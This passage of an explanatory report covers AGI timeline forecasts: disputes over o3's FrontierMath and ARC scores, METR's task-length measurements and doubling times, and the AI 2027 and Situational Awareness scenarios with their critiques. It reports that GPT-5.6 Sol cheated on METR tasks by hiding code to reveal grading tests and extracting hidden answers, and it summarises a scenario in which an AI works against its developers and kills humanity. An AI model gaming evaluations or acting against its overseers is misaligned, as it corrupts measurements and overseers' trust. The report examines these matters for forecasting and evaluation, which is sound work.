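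Amodei wrote in February, after an AI summit in Paris, that AI might amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. On 4 March the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein wrote that people in AI labs and government who used to expect AGI in five to fifteen years now expected it in two or three. Ten days later Kevin Roose, another Times columnist, wrote that at least one company would probably claim in 2026 or 2027 that it had built AGI.

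Not everyone's timelines got shorter. In March, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, still put AGI five to ten years away. By April, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the best-known forecasters of early AGI, had moved his median later, to 2028, while newspapers were moving toward earlier dates.

Much of the new mood rested on the same sort of evidence as the old one. Klein and Axios relied on insiders, as Reuters and Bloomberg had in November, and Altman and Amodei had the same financial interests as before. The difference was that the optimists could point to published scores and, from late January, to DeepSeek's method. DeepSeek claimed that its model roughly matched o1, and Meyer wrote that the benchmarks seemed to bear this out. A second company had got similar results by a method anyone could read, so it was hard to dismiss the gains as a product of how OpenAI presented its results.

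### The FrontierMath dispute

OpenAI had commissioned and owned the 300 problems at the core of the FrontierMath benchmark, and it had access to most of the solutions. Epoch AI did not acknowledge OpenAI's support until the day of the o3 announcement, in a footnote to its paper, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems, and many had not known who was funding the work.

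Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that the contract barred Epoch from naming OpenAI publicly without its permission, which came only shortly before the launch. Epoch conceded that it could have told contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and Epoch was preparing 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed OpenAI's score but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested o3 on those 50. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AGI, called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful".

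Epoch tested the publicly released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%, according to *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025), a TechRepublic article. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* says OpenAI may have scored higher because it used better software around the model, let the model compute for longer, or ran it on a different selection of problems. According to the forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, Glazer said that OpenAI's runs used drastically longer reasoning than users could get. The 25% was probably a genuine score that customers could not have reproduced.

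Later evidence also bears on whether OpenAI's access to the solutions helped its models. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro, a much later OpenAI model, solved 52% of the main set's problems that Epoch had not held out and 42% of those it had. On the hardest tier, the model solved 55% of the held-out problems and 25% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. These results can't settle what happened with o3, but they give no sign that OpenAI gained from its access. A bigger problem for the old scores of 25% and 10% is that both come from a set with many faulty problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that Epoch corrected errors in 42% of all problems in June 2026.

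### What became of the ARC score

ARC Prize disclosed in its original post that OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. This was legitimate, and the leading competition entry had also fine-tuned a language model. But ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 without this training, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much of the jump from GPT-4o's 5% came from it.

The o3 that OpenAI released on 16 April 2025 was a different model from the one it showed in December. It used less test-time compute, was tuned for chat, and had not been trained directly on ARC puzzles. It scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). At the high setting it timed out so often that it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles. Marcus, in *OpenAI’s dirty December o3 demo doesn’t readily replicate*, treated these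 results as proof that the December result had been for show.

He was right that customers did not get the model from the demonstration, but the one they got scored about ten times as high as GPT-4o with no direct training on the puzzles. ARC Prize's later table, *Which AI reasoning model is best*, lists the released o3 at 60.8% on its high setting, for 50 cents a puzzle. The demonstration model scored much higher but cost far more to run.

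The puzzles were also easier to solve by brute force than their five-year record suggests. Chollet and colleagues found that the 2020 competition entries together solved 49% of the private puzzles, mainly by using programs to try huge numbers of candidate rules. Most of the puzzles need only one or two steps of reasoning, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field. ARC Prize itself noted that by the time o3 appeared, a large combination of low-compute competition entries could reach 81% on the private set.

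ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, was meant to close these gaps. Its puzzles combine several rules or require steps that each depend on the last. ARC Prize tested them on members of the public and kept only those that at least two people solved. On average, 75% of human attempts at a puzzle succeeded. The released version of o3 scored 3.0% that May, and Chollet and colleagues treat any score under 5% as noise. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that competitors reached 24% by the end of the year.

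### What the result justified

By the end of January 2025, anyone who had concluded in November 2024 that AI progress was about to stall had good reason to change their mind. Two companies had shown that reasoning training produced large gains on mathematics, code and unfamiliar puzzles. The gains held up after most of the later corrections, although they shrank. A score of 53% or 60% on ARC-AGI-1 is still far above GPT-4o's 5%.

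It was much less clear how long the gains would last. OpenAI had made the jump from o1 to o3 partly by using ten times as much compute for training. A company can repeat such an increase quickly only while reasoning training uses a small share of its chips. Once reasoning training uses most of them, it can grow no faster than the company's total compute.

Chollet's position in December, that people should revise their expectations a lot but that o3 was still not AGI, fits the evidence best. A forecaster could reasonably have moved some probability towards earlier dates. But cutting an estimate from five or fifteen years to two or three also required assuming that skill at problems with easily checked answers would carry over to work where checking is slow, expensive or a matter of judgement. Nearly all of o3's scores came from problems with easily checked answers, so they were not evidence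 for that assumption.

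## What do measurements of task length show, and how far can they be projected?

In March 2025 METR proposed measuring AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in the time a skilled person needs for them. This partly avoids two problems with other tests. An employer can't tell from puzzle scores like o3's which jobs a model can now do, and a test stops being informative once models score near 100%. People who expected AGI within a few years soon relied heavily on METR's chart of this measure, and the forecast behind *AI 2027* drew on it too.

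### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, began with 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. A person needs one to 30 seconds for 66 of them, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, and one minute to 30 hours for another 97. Those 97 include fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (nine minutes) and speeding up a trading program about 30-fold without changing what it does (eight hours). The last seven are research problems in machine learning, which METR rated at eight hours each. A program scores every task.

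METR then timed contractors on the tasks. They had about five years' experience on average and earned bonuses for finishing quickly. METR took the geometric mean time of the successful attempts as each task's length. For 21 tasks it had no human times, so researchers estimated the length.

Each model attempted each task about eight times, using software that let it run commands and see the results. METR counted every attempt as a pass or a fail, then fitted a logistic curve to each model's results:

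p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time a person needs. The fit chooses h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any other success rate:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

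At 80% the bracket equals 1/4. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, so β is about 0.6. On this curve, its chance of success is 82% on a one-hour task, 56% on an eight-hour task and 37% on a 30-hour task. Its success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a small change in the fit can move the 50% horizon by hours.

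The last step is to fit a straight line through the best models of their time, plotting the logarithm of h against release date. The slope gives the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days, between GPT-2 in 2019, which had a horizon of two seconds, and o3 in 2025, which had one of 110 minutes.

Models usually finish tasks much faster than people when they succeed, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model works for two hours. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a model does not have an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page of current estimates, reports that on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on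 the rest.

### From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

In January 2026 METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and remeasured the main models. The first five rows below come from that release, and the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from a March note by METR (2026) on its modelling assumptions.

| Model | Year | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (first version) | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
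| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 11 h 59 min | very wide |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | at least 16 hours | no reliable estimate |

The intervals for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in the table overlap too much to tell which is better. The trend is more certain than any single model's estimate, because if METR happened to choose tasks that were easy for their length, every model would look better by a similar amount and the slope would barely change.

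METR has published several doubling times, and people have quoted each of them as the pace of AI progress.

| Models included | Original 170 tasks | January 2026 set, 228 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days (old estimates for models before 2023) |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

Most of the difference between the doubling times of seven months and 89 days comes from the starting date, because horizons grew faster after 2023 than before. The change of tasks accounts for the rest. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. On the new set, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different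 mix of difficulty. It remeasured only 14 of the 33 earlier models, and it gives no confidence interval for the 89-day estimate.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves. A penalty term had pushed the slope, β, towards zero and made every curve too flat. This raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models and lowered those of the weakest. The correction reduced the estimates for recent models by up to 20% but barely changed those for older ones, so the estimated doubling time of 89 days was probably a little too short.

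Nobody knows whether the faster pace will last. Kwa and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning on long sequences of actions may explain it, and that the gain could be a one-time boost. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* (2026) makes a similar case. It puts growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of spending on compute.

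### From half a day to a month

Kwa and colleagues chose one month of work, 167 hours, as the milestone for their projections, partly because a new employee starts to be useful after about that long. Reaching it from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours requires log₂(167 / 12), or about 3.8, doublings. That would take about 15 months from February 2026 if each doubling takes four months, or about 27 months if each takes seven.

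A projection also depends on the horizon it starts from. METR publishes some of its tasks, and when it excluded those, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Someone who wants work done reliably might prefer to start from the 80% horizon.

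| Starting point, February 2026 | Doublings to 167 hours | Four-month doubling | Seven-month doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% horizon, all tasks (12 h) | 3.8 | spring 2027 | spring 2028 |
| 50% horizon, private tasks only (7 h 11 min) | 4.5 | summer 2027 | autumn 2028 |
| 80% horizon, all tasks (about 70 min) | 7.2 | summer 2028 | spring 2030 |

Projections depend more on the doubling time than on the exact horizon of any one model. Kwa and colleagues calculated that halving o1's 39-minute horizon would delay the one-month milestone by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years. Their central estimate for the milestone was mid-2029, or as early as 2027 if the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 continued.

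The record since then favours the faster rate. Claude Opus 4.6 came about ten months after o3, which had a task length of two hours. Doubling every seven months would have raised that to about 5.4 hours, and doubling every four months to about 11.4. METR measured 12. Both measurements are noisy. Still, people close to the data have recently underestimated progress. Planned Obsolescence (2026), a newsletter by a forecaster who now works at METR, published predictions for the year on 14 January and a month later called those for software engineering "much too conservative".

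The rate may not stay constant either. METR spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If task horizons sped up similarly, projections that assume a doubling every four months would be too low for Anthropic's models. But METR also warned that progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period, and outsiders can't check the estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

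It is also unclear what a one-month horizon would mean. The tasks in METR's January set are all self-contained and take at most 30 hours, while most month-long jobs involve other people. In January, one of the paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), asked whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone for three years with a manager's usual feedback, or with none. METR has no tasks in which a person responds along the way, so its data can't answer that.

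### Other kinds of work, and few long tasks

Critics object that the tasks are nearly all software and research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) addressed this by applying the method to other areas, including self-driving and using a computer through its screen, though with less robust data. Horizons grew exponentially there too, but from very different levels. Models did about as well in mathematics as in software, while their horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. These results support exponential growth as a general pattern, but they also mean that a projected date for month-long software tasks can't be treated as a date for AGI.

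The small number of long tasks is a more serious weakness. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, METR has human times for only five. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* criticised the study, and one of the study's authors replied that the team had made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars.

METR argues that the tasks cover a roughly 10,000-fold range of lengths, so errors in individual times hardly affect the slope. This argument holds for the trend since 2019 but is weaker for recent models, whose horizons depend on the tasks with the least certain lengths. In a March note, METR found that four-fifths of its researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four of a task's true length. The longest values in noisy data tend to be too high, and METR calculated that correcting for this could cut Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by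 25% to 40%. Kwa and colleagues had identified an opposite bias, since they counted only successful human attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Nobody has measured which bias is larger.

### Half the time, or four times in five

An employer would rarely give an AI a job it fails half the time. In the original data, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. METR therefore expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. METR can't check this at 99%, because the test would need about 300 varied tasks in each length range, almost none of them faulty.

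By early 2026 the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons had widened, and Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is about a tenth of its 50% horizon. This is partly an effect of the logistic curve, which puts the chance of success on very short tasks close to 100%. Models sometimes fail such tasks, and the fit can allow for these failures only by flattening the whole curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. METR tested this by counting every task under 15 minutes as a success for Claude Opus 4.6. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% figure by up to 35% and raise the 80% figure by up to 100%.

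### Clean tasks and real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can check, while real work is usually vaguer. To see how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for "messiness" on 16 features, such as unclear feedback or a limited resource. Among tasks of the same length, each extra feature lowered success by about eight percentage points. Models improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones, which suggests that messiness lowers success by a fixed amount without slowing improvement. But no task had more than eight of the features, and the researchers thought that writing a good research paper would have nine to 15.

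The people METR timed were also new to each project. On a few real tasks in METR's own codebase, contractors took five to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A two-hour METR task may therefore take someone who knows the code only ten or 20 minutes.

In November 2026, Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google had released on their own use of AI. Naam found that the companies' models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he raised OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools. He calculated that benchmark-based estimates were 41 times too long for Google and 33 times too long for OpenAI. He had projected those estimates from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, rather than taking them from METR's measurements.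 The last 80% horizon on METR's chart, for Claude Mythos Preview, was about four hours, which is 27 times Google's figure and 15 times OpenAI's. Much of the gap at OpenAI could therefore come from the difference between how long tasks take a newcomer and how long they take someone who knows the project.

Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This claim is more damaging because a constant gap only delays the projected date, whereas the projection fails altogether if real work improves at a slower rate than the benchmark.

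OpenAI's data allow a rough check. Its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46%, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a November report on the Russian site iXBT. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. With typical task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, METR's formula converts these rates into a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours by the autumn, a doubling every five to six months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16.

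Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. OpenAI also warned that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents. If the pattern is real, though, Naam and the forecasters are both partly right, because the length of job that models sometimes finish is growing quickly, while the length they finish reliably has grown little.

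### Exponential, faster or slower?

Kwa and colleagues also tried fitting the growth of horizons over time with a straight line and with a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. Both fitted poorly, while the exponential explained at least 96% of the variation. That good fit can't exclude an S-curve, which looks exponential until it starts to level off. METR has found no levelling off from which to estimate a ceiling.

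Growth could also speed up. An AI that could do everything an expert can, however long the job, would have an infinite horizon, so the trend would have to steepen before such a system arrived. Estimates of how sharply are mostly guesswork. A METR author noted in January that changing a single setting for this in the AI Futures Project's model can move its date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

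### The ceiling, and three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. In its February progress report, METR (2026) wrote that most of the tasks behind its original calculation took contractors eight hours or less. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, it warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. The warning was about the measurements and doesn't mean that the models had stopped improving.

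In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's time horizon depends on how METR counts these attempts.

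| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | far beyond the reliable range |

Counting cheating as success would already put the model past the one-month milestone. Counting it as failure may be too harsh, since the model might have been able to solve the task without cheating. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several long tasks, which matter most. The upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work.

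METR considered none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. That judgement is sensible, but because METR used the trend to interpret the measurement, GPT-5.6 Sol can't count as new evidence that the trend continued.

### Longer tasks and judgement

METR has since changed its tests. In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 mainly on just five long, difficult tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), its next broad update, appeared on 20 November. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026),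 which summarises an MIT Technology Review account.

Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The short timelines of early 2025 depended on skill at problems with easily checked answers carrying over to work like this, and by November 2026 it had not carried over far enough on these two tasks.

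## What did the scenario essays claim, and how have they fared?

Two long essays projected trends in AI into scenarios with specific dates. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, before talk of a scaling wall began. Kokotajlo's group published *AI 2027* in April 2025, shortly after METR's paper on task length. In both, AI takes over AI research and soon surpasses human ability.

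### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner estimated that the computing power used to train the largest models grew roughly threefold a year, and that better algorithms contributed about as much again. Together they would multiply effective compute by about ten each year, or 10,000 over four years. He therefore expected the models of 2027 to improve on GPT-4 about as much as GPT-4 had on GPT-2, a jump he compared to a preschooler becoming a bright high-school student. He expected further gains from "unhobbling", his word for letting a model use abilities it already has by giving it tools or time to think. OpenAI's o1, released three months after the essay, fits that description well.

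Aschenbrenner concluded from this that AGI by 2027 was plausible. He then argued that many copies of such a system, all doing AI research, could make ten years of algorithmic progress in a year or less, which would lead to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) by the end of the decade.

The growth rates were the least controversial part of Aschenbrenner's argument. By Kaplan's exponent, 10,000 times the effective compute lowers a model's loss by about 37%, but no law translates a lower loss into years of schooling. Aschenbrenner assumed that ability would keep rising as it had between GPT-2 and GPT-4. His step from AGI to superintelligence also assumes that more researchers can speed up progress without a matching increase in chips.

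His nearer-term predictions have held up well. Prajan (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, quotes a New Yorker profile that credits him with correctly predicting AI spending on the scale of the US defence budget, Chinese spying on AI companies, trouble for traditional software firms and AI that outperforms PhDs at intellectual tasks. The profile is generous on the last item, since in late 2026 METR's staff found that none of the tests AI models had designed for them were useful. His claims about AGI and superintelligence, which made the essay famous, are still unresolved.

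### The story in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells its story month by month. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds a series of AI agents and uses each one to help develop the next. By mid-2027 the agents do most of OpenBrain's research, and the company makes algorithmic progress ten times as fast as people could alone, a "progress multiplier" of 10. OpenBrain then creates Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher. By November 2027, 400,000 copies of Agent-4's successor are working together as "a near-perfect hive mind" (quoted in Second Thoughts, *When Decades Become Days*).

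The story splits when OpenBrain's staff catch Agent-4 working against them. In one ending the company keeps racing against China, and AI eventually kills everyone to make room for solar panels and data centres. In the other, a committee cuts the agents off from their shared memory and slows the work down.

AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, one of the technical supplements, assumes that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and estimates how long it would then take to reach full superintelligence. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at the leading company can do, much faster and more cheaply. The forecast estimates that the remaining research would take people about a hundred years without AI, but only about a year with AI doing it.

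Steve Newman, a software engineer and blogger, called this a bet against Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up part of a job is limited by the part that isn't sped up. If 99% of a project becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project gets only 100 times faster. Newman said the forecast needs a 250-fold speed-up, so less than 0.4% of the work could stay at human pace. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose reply the AI Futures Project endorsed, answered that a system better than the best human researchers would leave no tasks that only people could do. He accepted that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still be a bottleneck, and thought the question was how far better research judgement could make up for it.

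Newman's worry applies to today's models, which are not superhuman researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models. Because their success rates are so uneven, the speed of much of the work still depends on people.

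### What sets the date

The scenario also needed a date for the superhuman coder. One of the authors' two methods extended METR's trend, and its inputs were simple enough to check by hand:

- AI in early 2025 could do 15-minute tasks with 80% success.
- That horizon doubled every 4.5 months, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months.
- Growth was either exponential, with a constant doubling time, or "superexponential", with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. Each forecaster gave each curve a probability of roughly 40%.
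- A superhuman coder would need a horizon of 10 years according to Eli Lifland, and of six weeks according to his co-author Nikola Jurkovic.

The model then added a few months for the coder to become cheap and fast. Finally, it shortened the whole period to allow for AI speeding up research along the way. Leaving out those last two adjustments and counting a month of work as 167 hours gives these waiting times from early 2025:

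| Horizon required | Doublings needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six weeks (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months (late 2028) | 29 months (mid-2027) |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16 | 73 months (early 2031) | 37 months (early 2028) |

The two forecasters' thresholds differ by a factor of 80. This difference moves the date by more than two years on the exponential curve, but by only eight months on the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months in total. The horizon therefore becomes infinite before the end of 2028, wherever it starts and whatever threshold the forecaster chooses.

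The dates depend mainly on the doubling time, the shape of the curve and how much AI is assumed to help with research. If each doubling took 5% less time than the one before, instead of 10% less, Lifland's threshold would move from early 2028 to spring 2029. If the doubling time were nine months, every waiting time in the table would double.

### The critique and the reply

Peter Johnson, a commenter on Reddit and the forum LessWrong, tested the superexponential curve by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median date for a superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026. In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal examined the code and published a much longer critique.

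One of titotal's objections was to the shape of the curve. "Superexponential" means only "faster than exponential", and many curves fit that description. The forecast argued that the step from week-long to year-long tasks should need few new skills, and titotal replied that an amateur with tutorials might manage a week's job but not a year's. The simulations drew random values for the doubling time but used exactly 10% and exactly 15 minutes every time, even though the 10% figure affects the answer more than almost any other input.

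Titotal also found little testing against past data. Even the model's "exponential" began from a recent, faster rate of progress that might have been a temporary burst, rather than the seven-month doubling time METR had measured since 2019. Some of the supporting reasoning was also wrong. One argument was based on companies now releasing models sooner after training, but that makes recent progress look faster than it was, because older models had been ready for months before anyone outside could measure them. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

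The authors took most of this well. Lifland checked the critique for factual errors and promised several changes, and a June update to the model allowed for uncertainty in the 10%. In a reply to Johnson and other critics, the authors admitted that they had built the superexponential curve in a "quick-and-dirty way" and should have made its influence clearer, but they still thought such a curve was a real possibility. They also said their views rested more on a different method, which estimated when AI would master a benchmark of research tasks and added time for each gap between the benchmark and real work. Titotal criticised that method too.

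Later evidence supports each side on a different point. METR's horizons have since doubled about every four months, so the fast starting rate has held up better than titotal's doubts suggested. But METR's data do not establish that each doubling is shorter than the last. By August 2026, the forecasters saw "huge weaknesses" in using time horizons (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They no longer knew whether any finite horizon corresponds to full automation of coding, and they preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up a company's engineers.

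### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published the best-known rival view, *AI as Normal Technology*, the same month as the scenario. The paper compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people remained in charge. It argued that better models only start that process, because companies then have to turn them into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they work. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines.

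Narayanan and Kapoor also questioned what test scores mean, since a model can do well on a bar exam and still be unable to do a lawyer's job. They thought institutions were right to adopt AI slowly in medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous, and they doubted that "superintelligence" was a useful concept. They expected people to spend more of their time supervising and controlling AI systems, and wanted governments to make society resilient to accidents and misuse instead of planning for a sudden takeover.

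Most of this argument does not address the central mechanism of *AI 2027*, in which AI speeds up research inside one company before the rest of the economy has adopted it. The policy writer Anton Leicht tried to address it by arguing that AI companies need successful products to keep raising money for chips, so slow adoption would slow research as well. The AI Futures Project replied that the crucial phase would last only about a year, and that private demonstrations would keep investors paying for that long. The two sides differ most over whether AI can speed up AI research without first succeeding in the wider world, in which case slow adoption would not protect anyone from what happens inside the companies.

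### Was 2027 anyone's median?

None of the scenario's authors had 2027 as their median forecast when they published it. Lifland said in an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the story's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was even later.

A story told one likely step at a time will usually show faster progress than its author's median forecast. The authors gave the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30% chance of interrupting progress. Each interruption is unlikely, so the story includes none of them. But if they are independent, the chance that at least one interrupts progress is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

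The distinction got lost as the audience grew. Almost a million people visited the website of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* within a few weeks, according to a round-up of responses to it. Its authors spoke at Harvard, at OpenAI and to the Federation of American Scientists, and appeared on shows including the New York Times's *Hard Fork* and the conservative host Glenn Beck's programme. Vice President JD Vance told the Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read the paper by Kokotajlo, a recent guest of Douthat's, though this does not mean that Vance believed its dates.

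Kokotajlo's forecasting record helped the scenario get attention. In 2021 he had written a forecast of the next five years of AI that Astral Codex Ten considered remarkably accurate. The blog's list of his mistakes included two events that came sooner than he had predicted, American limits on chip exports to China and an AI that beat people at the board game Diplomacy.

When the authors published later dates at the turn of 2026, much of the press treated them as a retreat from a 2027 prediction. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* described the authors as "backpedaling". The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* contrasted the early 2030s with 2027. But it also quoted a post by Kokotajlo pointing out that his group had always expected a date later than 2027 and had since moved it back only slightly.

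### Later, then earlier again

The later dates came with a new model, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind the scenario. Much of the difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI would help before it could fully automate coding. Kokotajlo's own forecast shifted less than the model's, and it moved earlier again within months.

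| When | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The August and November rows use a harder milestone than the two rows above them: a superhuman AI researcher. This is a system so good that a company would rather keep it and fire its human researchers than employ the best people in the world without AI.

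On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought this researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed the work. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. They inferred that using AI made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of so large a speed-up by November below 4%.

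They then tried several ways of projecting the date. Simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's figure, and the median date among these was February 2027, three months away. This second result deserves less weight, because the model had considered those futures very unlikely, and a model that has just failed so badly may match the figure for the wrong reasons. They said they could not firmly explain the failure, and adding a second condition, a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, moved the date later. METR's own estimate was also very uncertain.

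Even sympathetic readers thought the scenario went too far. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and complained that many people were only now reacting to what the companies had been saying for months. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) found that most people worried about AI risks still expected them to be a few years off. Naam, by contrast, argued from the year's data that the length of real work tasks AI could reliably finish had fallen further behind the scenario's projections.

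### How the authors graded themselves

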